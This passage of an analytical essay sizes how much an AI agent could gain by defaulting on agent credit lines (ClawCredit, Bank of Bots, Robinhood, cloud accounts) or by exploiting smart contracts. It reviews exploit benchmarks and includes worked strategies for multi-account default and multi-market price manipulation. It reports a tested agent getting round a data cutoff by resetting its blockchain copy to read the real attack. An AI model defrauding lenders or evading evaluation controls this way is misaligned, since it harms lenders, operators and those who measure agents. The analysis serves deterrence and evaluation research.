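An existing customer faces the same comparison. The money spent on the first account is gone either way, but a customer who defaults has to spend k again to get another account. A customer who will never need credit again avoids that expense and can profit from defaulting at any credit limit.

The cost k is probably low. It includes the invitation, the effort of preparing the registration material and any fees. The purchases that build a credit history add little to it, because the agent gets something for them, and if the borrower is also the seller, it gets the money back. Facilitators pay the network fees on most x402 payments. Ling and colleagues calculate that all 136.7 million settlements in their data could be reproduced for about $355,583 in fees, or about a quarter of a cent each. A long record of purchases is therefore weak evidence that a borrower is real. A record of repayments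 to t54 is better evidence, as long as the borrower had more to lose than the loan.

Raising limits gradually doesn't solve the problem unless the cost of earning them rises as fast. Suppose an account costs $10 to open and $2 a month to keep in good standing, and the lender starts with a limit of $5 and doubles it after every month of repayments.

| Months of repayment | Limit c | Total cost k | Gain from default |
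|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5 | $10 | −$5 |
| 1 | $10 | $12 | −$2 |
| 2 | $20 | $14 | $6 |
| 4 | $80 | $18 | $62 |
| 6 | $320 | $22 | $298 |

A patient borrower waits until its credit limit is high and then defaults. To make default unprofitable at every stage, the lender could start the limit at $10 or less and raise it by at most $2 a month. After a year the agent would have at most $34 of credit, which may be enough for x402 purchases but not for much else.

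A lender can tolerate some defaults, because fees from honest borrowers can cover the losses. If a share d of the money lent is never repaid, the lender needs a fee of at least d/(1 − d) on the money that is repaid to break even. That is 5.3% when one dollar in twenty is lost and 100% when half is lost. Honest borrowers will leave long before the fee reaches 100%, but raising it doesn't deter borrowers who never intend to repay.

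A single borrower can also do this with N accounts, which can mature at the same time, for a gain of N(c − k). In the example, 100 accounts would yield $29,800 after six months, although no account has a limit above $320. Splitting the borrowing across accounts increases the gain on ClawCredit, but not on Aave, because ClawCredit's limit applies to each account.

The gain then depends on how many invitations a borrower can obtain, whether t54 notices that several agents resemble each other, and how much t54 will lend in total. An estimate of the largest gain should multiply the limit by the number of accounts the agent could plausibly open, capped at t54's total lending. Neither number is public.

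### Dong's waiting period

*Towards anonymous undercollateralized loans* (Dong, 2023) models a lender that uses a probation period to make k large enough without knowing who the borrower is. A new borrower must first take fully secured loans for τ years. After that, the lender accepts less collateral and gives up the right to liquidate. A borrower who defaults can open a new address, but must begin again with τ years of secured loans.

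Let P be the loan, r its interest rate, l the collateral as a fraction of the loan, and ρ the change in the collateral's value over the year. A defaulting borrower gives up the collateral and keeps the loan. Default therefore pays in the short run when l(1 + ρ) < 1 + r, and the immediate gain is

P[(1 + r) − l(1 + ρ)].

This gain plays the part of c in the simpler rule. The part of k falls to the cost of spending τ years on secured loans. Let b be the interest rate on those loans, s their collateral ratio, y what the borrower can earn on collateral that is not tied up, and ρ̄ the average of ρ. In Dong's model, each year without access to the better loans costs the borrower

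P[b − r + lρ̄ + (s − l)y(1 + ρ̄)].

Dong sets τ at three years, b and y at 2%, and s at 2, so that a secured loan needs collateral of twice its value. The better loan starts with collateral equal to the debt (l = 1), so it becomes undercollateralised only if the collateral's value then fails to keep up with the interest. For the collateral's return, Dong uses the S&P 500 index of US shares from 1925 to 2023, which returned an average of 11.77% a year. On these assumptions, honest repayment is the better strategy at any interest rate up to 10.80%.

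On a $10,000 loan at 10.80%, losing access costs the borrower $521 a year, or about $1,500 over three years after discounting. In the years when default is profitable, the borrower also gains about $1,500 from it on average. The limit is there because default becomes the better choice at a higher rate.

But the formula overstates the punishment because it treats the two kinds of loan inconsistently. The term lρ̄ counts the growth of the collateral, here $1,177 a year, as a gain for the honest borrower. The model counts no such gain for borrowers with secured loans, although they too recover their collateral with its growth. Without that term, the borrower of the better loan pays $1,080 a year in interest instead of $200, and earns about $224 on the $10,000 of collateral that the loan frees. This leaves the borrower $656 a year worse off than with a secured loan, so being sent back to secured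 loans is not a punishment.

If the growth is treated equally, a lender in Dong's example can hardly offer the loan. Even at an interest rate of 2%, which is no more than the lender earns on secured loans, three years of punishment would cost the borrower roughly $670, while a profitable default would gain the borrower about $1,200 on average. Dong's 1.8 million simulation runs match the 10.80% figure, but they use the same payoffs as the formula, so they could not reveal the inconsistency.

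ClawCredit lends without collateral, so l is zero, the disputed term disappears, and the gain from defaulting is the whole debt. At 2% interest, a borrower who defaults on $10,000 avoids repaying $10,200. Losing access costs the borrower about $447 a year, the return on the $20,000 of collateral that a secured loan would tie up. At Dong's discount rate of 2%, the waiting period would have to last about 31 years, instead of three, to make repayment worthwhile.

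The model also assumes that the borrower wants to keep borrowing indefinitely and cares about the distant future. Dong finds that the highest workable rate falls as borrowers become less patient. An agent that its operator will switch off next month has no reason to care about a three-year wait. The model also assumes that a borrower uses one address at a time, but a borrower with enough collateral could take secured loans from several addresses at once and always have an address ready for the next default.

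Dong lists measures that could help in practice, such as other services refusing assets that came from a defaulter, or loan contracts restricting how the borrower spends the money. ClawCredit already restricts spending, because t54 pays the seller directly. Dong also warns that borrowers could build a false credit history by lending to themselves, and suggests that each lender count only the loans it made.

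Another drawback of the waiting period is that an agent without assets cannot take out secured loans to begin with. A lender to such an agent has to keep the credit limit very small, make accounts hard to obtain, or rely on the person or company behind the agent, as Bank of Bots does.

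## Credit granted to the human or company behind the agent

A lender can avoid many of the problems of lending to an anonymous agent by relying on the agent's operator. In 2026 Bank of Bots, a US company that offers accounts and loans to AI agents, announced what it called the world's first loan to an AI agent. The agent applied, signed the agreement with its own cryptographic key and received USDC in a wallet on Base. But its human operator had already passed an identity check, according to FF News' *Bank of Bots Emerges from Stealth to Launch the First Financial Infrastructure* (2026).

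Cards, brokerage accounts and cloud services also let an agent spend on credit that a person or company must repay. Some lenders advance money against receivables (payments a business is due to collect), but the borrowers are not yet AI agents. The table compares these arrangements.

| Form of credit | Who borrows | What sets the limit | How soon misuse shows | Who bears the loss first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
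| Bank of Bots loan | The agent, on paper | Unpublished | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Robinhood card for agents | The cardholder | A monthly cap, or the card's available credit | At once with alerts on, otherwise on the next statement | The cardholder |
| Robinhood trading account for agents | The customer, if the account has margin | The deposit plus any margin loan | At each trade | The customer |
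| Cloud and model bills | The customer | Usage quotas and the time until somebody looks | Hours to a month | The customer |
| Credit Coop's loans to card companies | The card company | Payments due, checked against Visa's records | About a day | The card company, then the lender |

### Who owes the Bank of Bots loan

Bank of Bots' announcement contains no loan amount, interest rate or repayment date, and does not identify who owes the money if the agent fails to pay. In May 2026, the agent instructions that Bank of Bots publishes on ClawHub had no command for requesting a loan.

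An identity check does not by itself make the operator liable. An operator that signed or guaranteed the loan agreement owes the debt. If only the agent signed, the lender would have to argue that the agent was acting for its operator. That argument fits Gong's view that whoever delegates to an agent remains responsible. But Bank of Bots might find it awkward to make in court, because its chief executive, Adam Wininger, has said that a machine now has "its own credit line". If the operator doesn't owe the debt, the loan is no safer than one from ClawCredit, and an agent that defaults gains the whole amount.

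Bank of Bots based the loan partly on the agent's payment history on the blockchain. It didn't explain in the announcement what else it considered, but this could be the operator's own finances. Its BOB Score, which runs from 0 to 100, is based on payment volume, the variety of counterparties, the age of the account and past repayments. Volume and variety are easy to fake, as the circular x402 payments showed, so past repayments are probably the most informative.

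If the operator switches the feature on, the score also changes how much an agent may spend. An agent with a score of 80 or more may spend 1.5 times the limit the operator set, and an agent below 45 may spend 0.6 times that limit. If the limit is $1,000, an agent with a score of 80 or more could spend $1,500, so an estimate of the largest gain should use the higher figure.

The operator can freeze the agent's payments with a kill switch, and Bank of Bots' software can send an alert for each payment made through it. But the loan went to a self-custodied wallet. If the agent alone holds the key, it could pay people without using the software, and neither the spending limit nor the kill switch would stop it.

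One operator can create several agents, each with its own wallets and limits. The identity check lets the lender add up the debts of all the agents under one operator, which makes it harder for the operator to borrow a little through each of a hundred accounts.

### Robinhood's card for agents

Robinhood opened its credit card and brokerage to customers' AI agents on 27 May 2026. An agent gets a virtual card linked to the customer's Gold Card and by default can't see the main card number or other account information, according to Robinhood (2026). The customer had to pass a credit assessment to get the Gold Card, so the lender relies on the customer's finances rather than on anything the agent has done.

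Robinhood's *Agentic Credit Card* describes two settings, a monthly limit and approval of each purchase. Fortune (2026) reported in May that customers can also ask for an alert when the agent spends more than a chosen amount. The payment firms Stripe and Ramp also offer virtual cards for agents.

A monthly limit can greatly reduce the largest gain. Suppose the customer has $15,000 of available credit and caps the agent at $500 a month. The agent can take $500 before the next month begins, or $1,000 within two days if it spends at the end of one month and the start of the next. Without the cap, it could presumably take the whole $15,000. Robinhood plans to open its Platinum Card to agents, and purchases on that card can go up to the holder's available credit.

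As with ClawCredit, an agent could turn the credit into cash by buying from a seller that it secretly controls. But a cardholder can dispute a card payment. According to Robinhood, Platinum Card holders can do so in the app for 60 days and don't have to pay the disputed amount during the investigation. If the dispute succeeds and the money comes back, the weaker of the two deterrence conditions applies. At a detection probability of 0.5, the bond for the uncapped card falls from $30,000 to $15,000.

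It is unclear how often such disputes would succeed. The customer connected the agent to the card and told it what to buy, so the card company could treat the purchase as authorised even if the customer didn't want it. Robinhood offers to review what the customer asked for and what the agent did, but doesn't promise a refund.

### Robinhood's trading accounts for agents

For trading, the customer opens a separate account and deposits money for the agent to use. The customer gets a notification for every trade and can disconnect the agent at any time. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) describes the account as walled off from the customer's main portfolio, but the agent can read the balances, positions and order history of all the customer's other Robinhood accounts, according to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*.

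Stealing directly from this account looks difficult. As of June 2026, the ten tools listed in Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* let an agent look up information and place or cancel stock orders, but none of them moves money out of the account. The agent could still do damage by trading badly, or by using the customer's money to push up the price of shares it holds elsewhere. At that time it could sell only shares it had already bought, so it could not take a short position in this account.

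Under Robinhood's terms, the customer assumes "all risk" for the agent's orders. A customer can hold at most ten individual investing accounts, including the agent's, and must have a main account in good standing. So an operator can't keep opening accounts under new names, as a ClawCredit borrower might.

The deposit limits the loss only if the account has no margin loan. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement* covers employees testing an unreleased Robinhood agent, not customers, but it shows what such an account might allow. Testers can open the agent's account with margin and could then lose more than they put in. If the agent borrows $10,000 against a $10,000 deposit and buys $20,000 of one stock, a 60% overnight fall would leave shares worth $8,000 and a debt of $10,000. The tester would lose the whole deposit and owe another $2,000.

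The employee agreement also lets the agent run automated tasks as often as once a minute, or up to 390 times in a normal US trading day. Each run may place several trades. Stopping the agent does not cancel orders that Robinhood has already received. Testers accept full responsibility if the agent's trades amount to market manipulation, whether or not they intended it.

Customers had more protection at the end of October 2026. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* describes approval of each trade as the default and lists continuous and scheduled trading as "coming soon". A customer who switches approvals off has to rely on notifications, which are a weak safeguard because an agent can trade many times before the customer checks their phone.

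In December 2025 the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers, warned them about AI agents that act beyond the user's "actual or intended scope and authority", according to Fortune (2026).

### Cloud and model bills

Cloud companies usually let established customers use computing power and pay at the end of the month. This is a loan to the customer, but any agent with access to the account can use it, and the cloud company may not know that an agent is involved.

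These accounts often limit how fast an agent can spend rather than how much. Let q be the number of machines it can run at once, r the hourly price of each and t the number of hours until someone stops it. The bill is

q × r × t.

If the quota allows 50 machines at $3 an hour and the agent starts them on a Friday evening, they cost $9,000 over a 60-hour weekend and $108,000 over a 720-hour month. The bill depends as much on how long the machines run before somebody notices as on the quota. The operator can shorten that time with budget alerts, but an alert doesn't stop the machines, so someone has to read it and act, or the operator has to set up an automatic shutdown.

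The customer owes the bill, and the supplier loses money only if the customer can't pay. The customer could try to recover the cost from the company that supplied the agent's model, but the liability caps described earlier would often leave the customer with most of it. The $2,400 cap in that example covers about a quarter of the weekend's bill.

An agent that uses the computing power itself gets the full benefit, but one that wants cash gains less than the customer loses, because it would have to resell the computing time or mine cryptocurrency with it. This credit could matter most for a breach that needs a lot of computation, since neither a flash loan nor a stock account can pay for computing time.

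Small customers often have to pay for model use in advance. Bank of Bots presents its credit lines as a way to avoid prepaying for each request or computing job, according to The Paypers. In effect, it wants to give agents the month of credit that larger companies get from their suppliers.

### Lending against card receipts

Visa's programme with Credit Coop, a lender that runs its loans through smart contracts, shows how a lender can control repayment without holding collateral worth more than the loan. The borrowers are companies that issue Visa cards linked to stablecoins. They have to pay Visa for their customers' purchases before the customers pay them, and Credit Coop lends them the money to do so. AI agents are not borrowers in the programme.

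For Rain, the largest of these companies, the process runs as follows, according to Visa:

1. Visa sends a daily file showing how much Rain owes.
2. Credit Coop lends Rain the money, and Rain pays Visa.
3. Cardholders pay what they owe.
4. Their payments pass through a smart contract called the Spigot, which repays the loan before Rain receives the rest.

Visa reports more than $2.5 billion of lending since 2023 with no defaults. That total counts the same money each time it is lent. Spread over three years, it averages about $2.3 million a day. If borrowers repaid within a week, only about $16 million would have been outstanding at a time, or 0.6% of the total. The record also depends largely on one company, Rain, which accounts for about $2 billion of the lending, and it is Visa's account of its own programme.

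Credit Coop checks each borrower's debts against Visa's files, which the borrower doesn't control, so it should see a problem within about a day. It also plans to send the exact amount due that day straight to Visa's settlement address, so the borrower couldn't spend the money on anything else. PYMNTS's *Visa Tests Stablecoin Loans to Fund Card Program Growth* (2026) suggests that verified payment data could help lenders price risk and ask for less collateral.

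Two of the newer card programmes, Moto and Xplace, let cardholders pay at the end of the month, so some of the lending lasts weeks rather than days. If cardholders don't pay, the card company has to repay the lender from other funds. If it doesn't, the lender loses the money, because its only security is what cardholders owe.

Lenders to companies that buy computer chips use a similar arrangement. The Defiant's *Bullish Provides USD.AI $100 Million Facility for GPU-Backed Loans* describes how USD.AI pays the equipment supplier through escrow, after an independent check that the machines work. Customers who rent the machines pay into an account that the lender controls, and loan payments come out of that account first.

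This would be hard to do with an agent that sells services for x402 payments, because such an agent usually gets paid before it delivers and so has no receivables to borrow against. A lender would have to rely on future sales, and the agent could avoid repaying by asking its customers to pay a different address. The method would suit an agent that earns its money through a platform that collects the payments and agrees to send them to the lender first. The agent would then gain little by defaulting, provided that the loan stayed smaller than the earnings already on the way.

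### Permission to spend, or credit of its own

PYMNTS's *AI Agents Need Permissioned Funding Sources. Not Company Bank Accounts* (2026) argues that an agent may need no money, only permission to spend. The company keeps its funds in one place and authorizes the agent to make approved commitments, with limits on the amount, the purpose and whom it may pay. The payment method, whether card, stablecoin or bank transfer, is a detail.

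Bank of Bots argues that an agent needs credit because it stops working when its wallet is empty, even if profitable jobs are waiting. An operator with money could solve this problem by topping up the wallet automatically. Separate credit for the agent helps when the operator has no cash to spare, or when a lender can judge the agent's earnings better than a bank can judge the operator's finances. An agent with no operator would also need it. The Bank of Bots loan is poor evidence for any of these cases, because the agent had an identified operator and the lender may have been relying on that operator.

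Permission works well only with a cap on total commitments, including those the firm hasn't paid yet. An agent with authority to commit a firm to future payments is already using the firm's credit, and a limit on each payment doesn't limit the total. If an agent can approve any number of invoices of up to $1,000, a hundred invoices could commit the firm to $100,000.

Agents that rely on their own record can borrow much less. Clawloan, a small service that makes unsecured loans to agents, starts new borrowers at $10 to $50 and allows $100 to $500 after at least five repayments. "Verified" agents can get $1,000 or more. As in the ClawCredit example, a borrower could repay five loans of $50 and then disappear with $500.

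Even some supporters of independent credit keep a human in charge for now. The developers of a project on a test network explain on Product Hunt that a human guardian controls each agent's account, but a built-in function can permanently transfer control to the agent. They say they will wait for the legal groundwork before any such transfer. Savings from agents and humans would fund the loans, and after a transfer these savers might have nobody to sue if the agent defaulted. The developers are considering a permanent ban after a single default, which would deter only an agent that couldn't return under another name.

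### What a lender can recover from the operator

An agent that owns nothing can commit a lot of money through its operator's credit. Suppose the operator has the $15,000 card without a cap, the cloud account from the earlier example, and a trading account with $10,000 of deposits and a $10,000 margin loan. Within a few days, the agent could spend $15,000 on the card, run up $9,000 in computing charges and buy $20,000 of shares, a total of $44,000. The agent does not gain all of this, because the shares stay in the operator's account. Each lender sees only its own part, and none would have lent the agent that much by itself.

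An honest operator has a strong reason to set tight limits because it pays for the agent's misconduct. But as with credit delegation on Aave, the operator's liability doesn't reduce what an agent pursuing its own profit can gain. The bond therefore has to cover all the credit that the agent can access and divert to its own use.

A dishonest operator faces a different calculation. An operator with enough assets gains nothing by spending borrowed money and refusing to repay, provided that the lender can win in court and collect. A company with few assets can be a much better vehicle for fraud. Let D be the debt and A the assets that creditors can reach. If the owner has secretly received the borrowed money through another business, and no court recovers it, the gain from default is

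D − A.

A company with debts of $50,000 and assets of $5,000 owes $45,000 more than its assets can cover. A personal guarantee from the owner increases the assets a lender can claim, which is one reason to ask for it. An identity check that verifies only the company's name doesn't increase those assets.

Other people the agent harms may find it harder than the lender does to sue the operator. The lender knows the operator's name, but someone who dealt only with the agent's wallet does not, and would probably need a court to make the lender disclose it. Robinhood's terms cover who pays between the company and its customer, but not what the customer owes anyone else.

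Some providers take the loss themselves. In September 2026 the payments company Ant International introduced a business account that an AI agent can hold. Ant monitors the agent in real time and covers 100% of losses when a malicious prompt tricks the agent or the agent misreads an instruction, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026). This may not cover an agent that understands its instructions and takes the money anyway. Full cover also gives the business less reason to watch the agent, so Ant has to rely on its own monitoring to limit losses.

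## Exploit tests that hand the agent its capital

Several research groups have measured, in dollars or as success rates, how well AI agents can attack smart contracts. Some attacks need money as well as a flaw to exploit, and in the two best-known tests the researchers supply that money, in effect giving the agent a free loan worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The dollar totals therefore can't be used directly as estimates of the largest gain an agent could make if it had to find a lender.

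An exploit is a program that uses a flaw in a contract to take funds from it. All the tests below run on private copies or simulations of a blockchain, so nobody loses real money.

### SCONE-bench and its million ETH

In 2025 Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working in the MATS and Anthropic Fellows research programmes, built SCONE-bench from 405 smart contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. The agent receives a contract's source code and a copy of the blockchain from a chosen moment, and has 60 minutes to work. It starts with 1,000,000 units of the chain's own currency (ETH on Ethereum, BNB on Binance Smart Chain) and succeeds if it gains at least 0.1 units.

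At $3,400 per ETH, roughly the price in mid-2024, the starting balance is worth $3.4 billion. That is almost a quarter of the value of all tokens Aave V3 held in May 2026, so an agent would struggle to borrow that much ETH in a single flash loan. The test also charges no fee for using the balance. An exploit that used all of it to gain 0.1 ETH would pass, but with a flash loan at Aave's standard fee of 0.05% it would lose nearly 500 ETH.

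Ten models together solved 207 of the 405 cases, taking $550.1 million in simulated funds. They may have read about many of those attacks during training, so the results on 34 contracts attacked after the models' training data ended are more useful. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of these contracts for up to $4.6 million, 92% of it from two contracts, FPC and WebKeyDAO.

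Xiao and colleagues call the $4.6 million a lower bound on the economic harm such agents could cause. That is reasonable for an attacker who has a million ETH or can borrow whatever an exploit needs. The figure could be too high for an agent with $1,000 and no lender, because some of the exploits may have used far more than $1,000.

Capital probably mattered much less in the second part of the study. In October 2025 the researchers ran Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws. Both agents found two new flaws, together worth $3,694. One let any caller collect someone else's fees, and the other let a caller increase its own token balance. Neither seems to have required a large sum up front. GPT-5's search cost $3,476 in model fees, which left an average profit of $109 per flaw.

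Xiao and colleagues conclude that an exploit's revenue depended mainly on how much money the contract held at the time. They reach this partly by elimination, since neither the complexity of the code nor the time between launch and attack predicted the loss across 48 contracts that attackers hit in 2025. One of the new flaws supports the conclusion directly. It was worth about $2,500 in October and would have been worth nearly $19,000 in June, when there was more money in the token's markets, though exploiting it took the same skill in both months. An estimate of the largest gain therefore goes out of date as deposits grow, even if the agent doesn't change.

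### A1 and the exploits that needed no capital

Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, tested six models on 36 real attacks from April 2021 to April 2025. Their system, A1, gives a model tools for reading a contract and running an exploit against a copy of the blockchain, and lets it revise the exploit up to four times. The agent starts with 100,000 ETH and 10 million each of the stablecoins USDC and USDT on Ethereum, or 100,000 BNB and 10 million each of USDT and BUSD on Binance Smart Chain. The stated purpose of this capital is to let agents write exploits without relying on flash loans.

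A1 requires the agent to finish with at least as much of every token as it started with. If the agent ends up short of a token, the system uses its gains to buy back the difference. Each exploit also runs as a single call to one contract, so the starting balance works much like a flash loan with no fee and a very high limit.

Giving the agent its capital is a milder assumption than it looks, because a real attacker could often have borrowed the money for one transaction at little cost. The smallest gain A1 recorded from an exploit was $648. At Aave's current standard flash loan fee, that exploit would have stayed profitable with a loan of up to about $1.3 million. But A1 leaves out the work of finding a large enough lender and writing the code to borrow.

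Together, the models solved 26 of the 36 cases, for a total of $9.33 million. A single 2021 attack on the exchange Uranium Finance accounted for $8.59 million of that. OpenAI's o3-pro, which found the most profitable version of the attack, was probably recalling the case from its training data. When Gervais and Zhou deleted all the contract's functions and left little more than its name and address, the model still described the flaw precisely. The five solved attacks from June 2024 or later, after o3-pro's training data ended, were worth about $120,000 in total.

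The Uranium exploit also needed almost no capital. An arithmetic error in the contract let anyone take most of a pool for a tiny payment. So A1 would still have made about 92% of its total if it had started with a few dollars, and the generous starting balance can have affected at most the other $740,000.

Nor did the balance let A1 take as much as the real attackers in the largest cases, as the following comparison shows.

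| Target | Real attackers took | A1 took |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium | $40.8 million | $8.59 million |
| SafeMoon | $8.57 million | $10,340 |
| SwapOS | $278,903 | $47,478 |
| Bamboo | $50,210 | $57,554 |

A1 stops at the first profitable exploit. Gervais and Zhou designed it to find exploits and left maximising revenue to later work. This is one reason the $9.33 million is a poor measure of the largest gain, even for an agent with unlimited capital.

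The agents also did worst where a large balance should have been most useful. They succeeded in 12% of runs on cases that required careful manipulation of a pool's reserves, compared with 40% on cases where a contract failed to restrict who could use a function. They had plenty of money in both, but manipulating reserves took long sequences of steps in the right order and with the right amounts.

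### GPT 5.4 and the missing borrowing step

Borrowed money matters most in attacks that manipulate a price, like the second bZx attack. In *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?*, Park and Gleason tested OpenAI's GPT 5.4 on 20 such attacks on Ethereum. Both work for a16z crypto, part of an investment firm that funds crypto companies. They ran the model in an ordinary coding agent with standard tools and counted a profit above $100 as a success.

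The agent first solved ten cases, but only because it had looked up the real attackers' transactions. When the researchers cut off access to later data, it solved two. One agent got around the restriction by resetting its private copy of the blockchain to a later date, reading the real attack there and then restoring the original date, until the researchers blocked that route too. Any test built on past attacks has this problem, so its success rate means little unless the agent was properly isolated from later data.

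Park and Gleason then gave the agent written guidance that covered types of flaw and how to investigate them, and included attack templates. The agent solved 14 cases, up from two. The guidance came from the same 20 incidents, so this result shows what the agent could do with nearly complete help. It may do less well on a new protocol.

The six remaining failures are the most informative result about credit. The agent identified the central flaw every time. In one case it also found where to get a flash loan and worked out how to inflate the value of the collateral, but it missed the step that made the attack profitable, in which two cooperating contracts borrowed repeatedly to build up leverage and drained several markets. The agent compared the cost of inflating the price with the profit from one market at a time, and each time decided that the attack wasn't worthwhile.

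A simplified example shows why that is a mistake. Suppose it costs $100,000 to inflate the price, and each of four lending markets then yields $60,000. Attacking any one market loses $40,000, but attacking all four gains $140,000, because the attacker pays the cost only once. (The real attack gained more by borrowing repeatedly as well.)

In another case the agent found the right strategy but underestimated its profit and gave up. The researchers had originally set the success threshold at $10,000. When they lowered it to $100, the agent persisted longer and solved more cases.

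GPT 5.4 was limited by its skill at turning credit into profit, not by access to credit, since any wallet can take out a flash loan. Some pages of guidance increased its successes sevenfold without any change in the credit available.

An agent weighs a bond against the gain it expects, which may differ from the gain it could make. An agent that thinks a breach is worth $5,000 may be deterred by a bond of $10,000 when p = 0.5, even if the breach is worth $500,000. Whoever sets the bond can't rely on that mistake, since a better model or better instructions could quickly correct it.

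### EVMbench's starting balance

OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) presents a test that the company built with the crypto investment firm Paradigm, using 117 flaws from 40 security audits. In the exploit tasks, the agent tries to drain contracts and is scored on the share of the target funds it takes. The results are percentages, so they don't directly give the largest gain in dollars.

OpenAI's announcement of EVMbench doesn't give the agent's starting balance. The tasks run on Anvil, a program that simulates a blockchain on one computer. Anvil gives each test account 10,000 ETH by default, the same amount the first bZx attacker borrowed. If EVMbench keeps that default, the agent starts with about $34 million at the ETH price used above, but the designers may have changed it.

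Each task starts from a clean chain without the contracts on the real Ethereum network. OpenAI says that some tasks use mock contracts instead. An agent therefore probably cannot take a flash loan from Aave or Morpho unless the task includes a copy. Its starting balance may be all the capital it can reach, in which case a high score is little evidence of its ability to borrow.

In February 2026 GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% on the exploit tasks, compared with 33.3% for GPT-5, released about six months earlier. Scores depend heavily on the set-up. A few weeks later, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) tested 15 combinations of model and settings in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, at 61.1%, and GPT-5.3-Codex reached at most 49.7%. They did not repeat most runs, so small differences between models mean little. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, found that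 at least four vulnerabilities labelled "high severity" in the dataset could not be exploited in practice.

Help raised scores here too. Peng and colleagues cite EVMbench's own experiments, in which detailed hints raised GPT-5.2's exploit score from 62.5% to 95.8%.

### When agents had to prepare the tokens themselves

Peng and colleagues also ran the test that comes closest to asking an agent to arrange its own capital. They collected 22 real attacks that took place after mid-February 2026, too late for any of the tested models to have trained on them. For each attack, the agent worked without hints on a copy of the blockchain from one block earlier. It had six hours to prepare the tokens it needed and make a profit.

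Five agents tried all 22 cases, and none of the 110 attempts made a profit. The agent best at finding flaws had detected 65% of those it was graded on. The agents often knew too little about the other contracts a protocol relied on, or gave up after several failed transactions. They also couldn't put together the necessary sequence of token approvals, flash loans and changes to the contracts' state.

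The difference between 61.1% and zero may not be due to capital, because the test also used more complicated contracts, gave the agents no hints, and required a net profit. Peng and colleagues don't state how much ETH the agents started with, and they didn't repeat the runs with the tokens already supplied. The result shows that in March 2026 these agents couldn't complete the whole task, which included borrowing.

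Results had changed by May, when *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) described a test on an updated SCONE-bench, using 12 attacks reported after 1 January 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts and took $35 million, while the next-best model took about $20 million. Anthropic tested its own models, but it has published the test's code and data, so others can check the result.

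Mythos Preview succeeded on all 12 attacks, while no agent in the other test succeeded on any of 22. Mythos Preview is a stronger model, had eight attempts at each contract, and faced a different set of attacks, any of which could help explain the gap. If the updated test still gives agents a million ETH or BNB, they also had no need to find a lender, but Cheng and colleagues don't restate the starting balance. Nobody has published a comparison that separates these explanations.

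The $4.6 million and $35 million figures come from different contracts, and revenue depends mainly on what a contract holds, so the rise doesn't mean that agents became more than seven times as capable. Comparing models on the same contracts is more reliable. On one set of 12 contracts, Cheng and colleagues estimate that revenue has doubled every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5. This trend can't continue on those contracts, because a model that already exploits all of them can improve only by taking more from each.

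In the 2025 test, GPT-5 took $1.12 million from a flaw in FPC. Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million from the same flaw because it looked for every pool the flaw affected. All the agents in that test started with the same balance, so the difference reflects skill and some luck, not access to money.

The other 2025 scores are now mainly of historical interest. Gervais and Zhou ran all their tests between 27 June and 2 July 2025, on models such as o3-pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Park and Gleason's test is more recent, but they had not yet been able to try Mythos Preview and said they planned to. Their score of two out of 20 therefore does not establish a limit on current models.

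### What a realistic budget would show

A rerun with less money would show how much of each total depends on capital. Suppose a test contains three flaws:

- Flaw A is worth $1,000 and needs no money.
- Flaw B is worth $500,000 and needs $20 million for one transaction.
- Flaw C is worth $200,000 and needs $5 million for several hours.

The table shows the most an agent could take with three different budgets, assuming a flash loan costs 0.05% and the agent can't exploit the flaws with smaller sums.

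| Agent's budget | Flaw A | Flaw B | Flaw C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | $1,000 | $500,000 | $200,000 | $701,000 |
| $1,000 and flash loans | $1,000 | $490,000 | $0 | $491,000 |
| $1,000 and no flash loans | $1,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,000 |

A test that gives the agent unlimited capital yields $701,000, but that figure applies only to an attacker who always has enough tokens, which theorists call a wealthy adversary. For an agent with $1,000, the figure is $491,000, and nearly all of that depends on flash loans.

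The researchers could do part of this without running any model again. They already have the working exploits, so they could replay each one with smaller and smaller starting balances and record the balance at which it stops working. Replaying only the FPC and WebKeyDAO exploits would cover 92% of SCONE-bench's $4.6 million. The researchers would also need to record whether each exploit fits in one transaction, since a flash loan can't fund one that doesn't.

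A replay may not show what an agent with less money would do, because the agent might find a version of the attack that needs less capital. To find out, the researchers would have to run the model again with $1,000, on a copy of the blockchain where the flash lenders still work. If it took much less than $491,000 in the example, as GPT 5.4 probably would have, the shortfall would come from its limited skill and not from its access to credit. If it took the full amount, its own wealth would barely affect the largest gain from flaws like A and B.

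The agent still could not exploit flaw C unless it found longer-term credit, but it might have time to look. Gervais and Zhou measured how long 18 past flaws had been open before they were attacked, and nine had been open for more than 24 days. However, another attacker may exploit the flaw first. A real attacker exploited one of SCONE-bench's two new flaws four days after the agents found it.

A realistic budget would also include the cost of searching. In the 2025 test, GPT-5 cost an average of $1.22 per contract, so an agent with $1,000 could have checked about 820 of the 2,849 contracts. Because the full set contained two exploitable flaws, the agent would have had about an even chance of finding neither and losing its money. Searching should be cheaper now, because the tokens (the units of text that models process and companies charge for) needed for a successful exploit fell by 70%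 over four generations of Claude models. A flash loan can't pay for the search, so the agent would need its own money, a credit line such as ClawCredit's, or access to its operator's account.

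## What each channel adds to the largest gain

The agent in the last example could take $1,000, $491,000 or $701,000, depending only on how much money it had to work with. It is therefore better to treat the largest gain as a function of capital than as a single number. Let G(K) be the most an agent can gain from a breach, on top of its honest earnings, when it can put up to K dollars into it. K consists of the agent's own money W and the credit C that it can use in the breach. For a leveraged bet on a price, K is the full size of the position. If the agent can also keep an amount U of the credit without repaying it, its total gain is

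G(W + C) + U,

and the deterrence condition calls for a bond of at least that total divided by p, the chance that a checker catches the breach. Working capital and leverage raise C, and default adds U. G never falls as K grows, because an agent can leave spare money unused.

### A pool that sells ETH too cheaply

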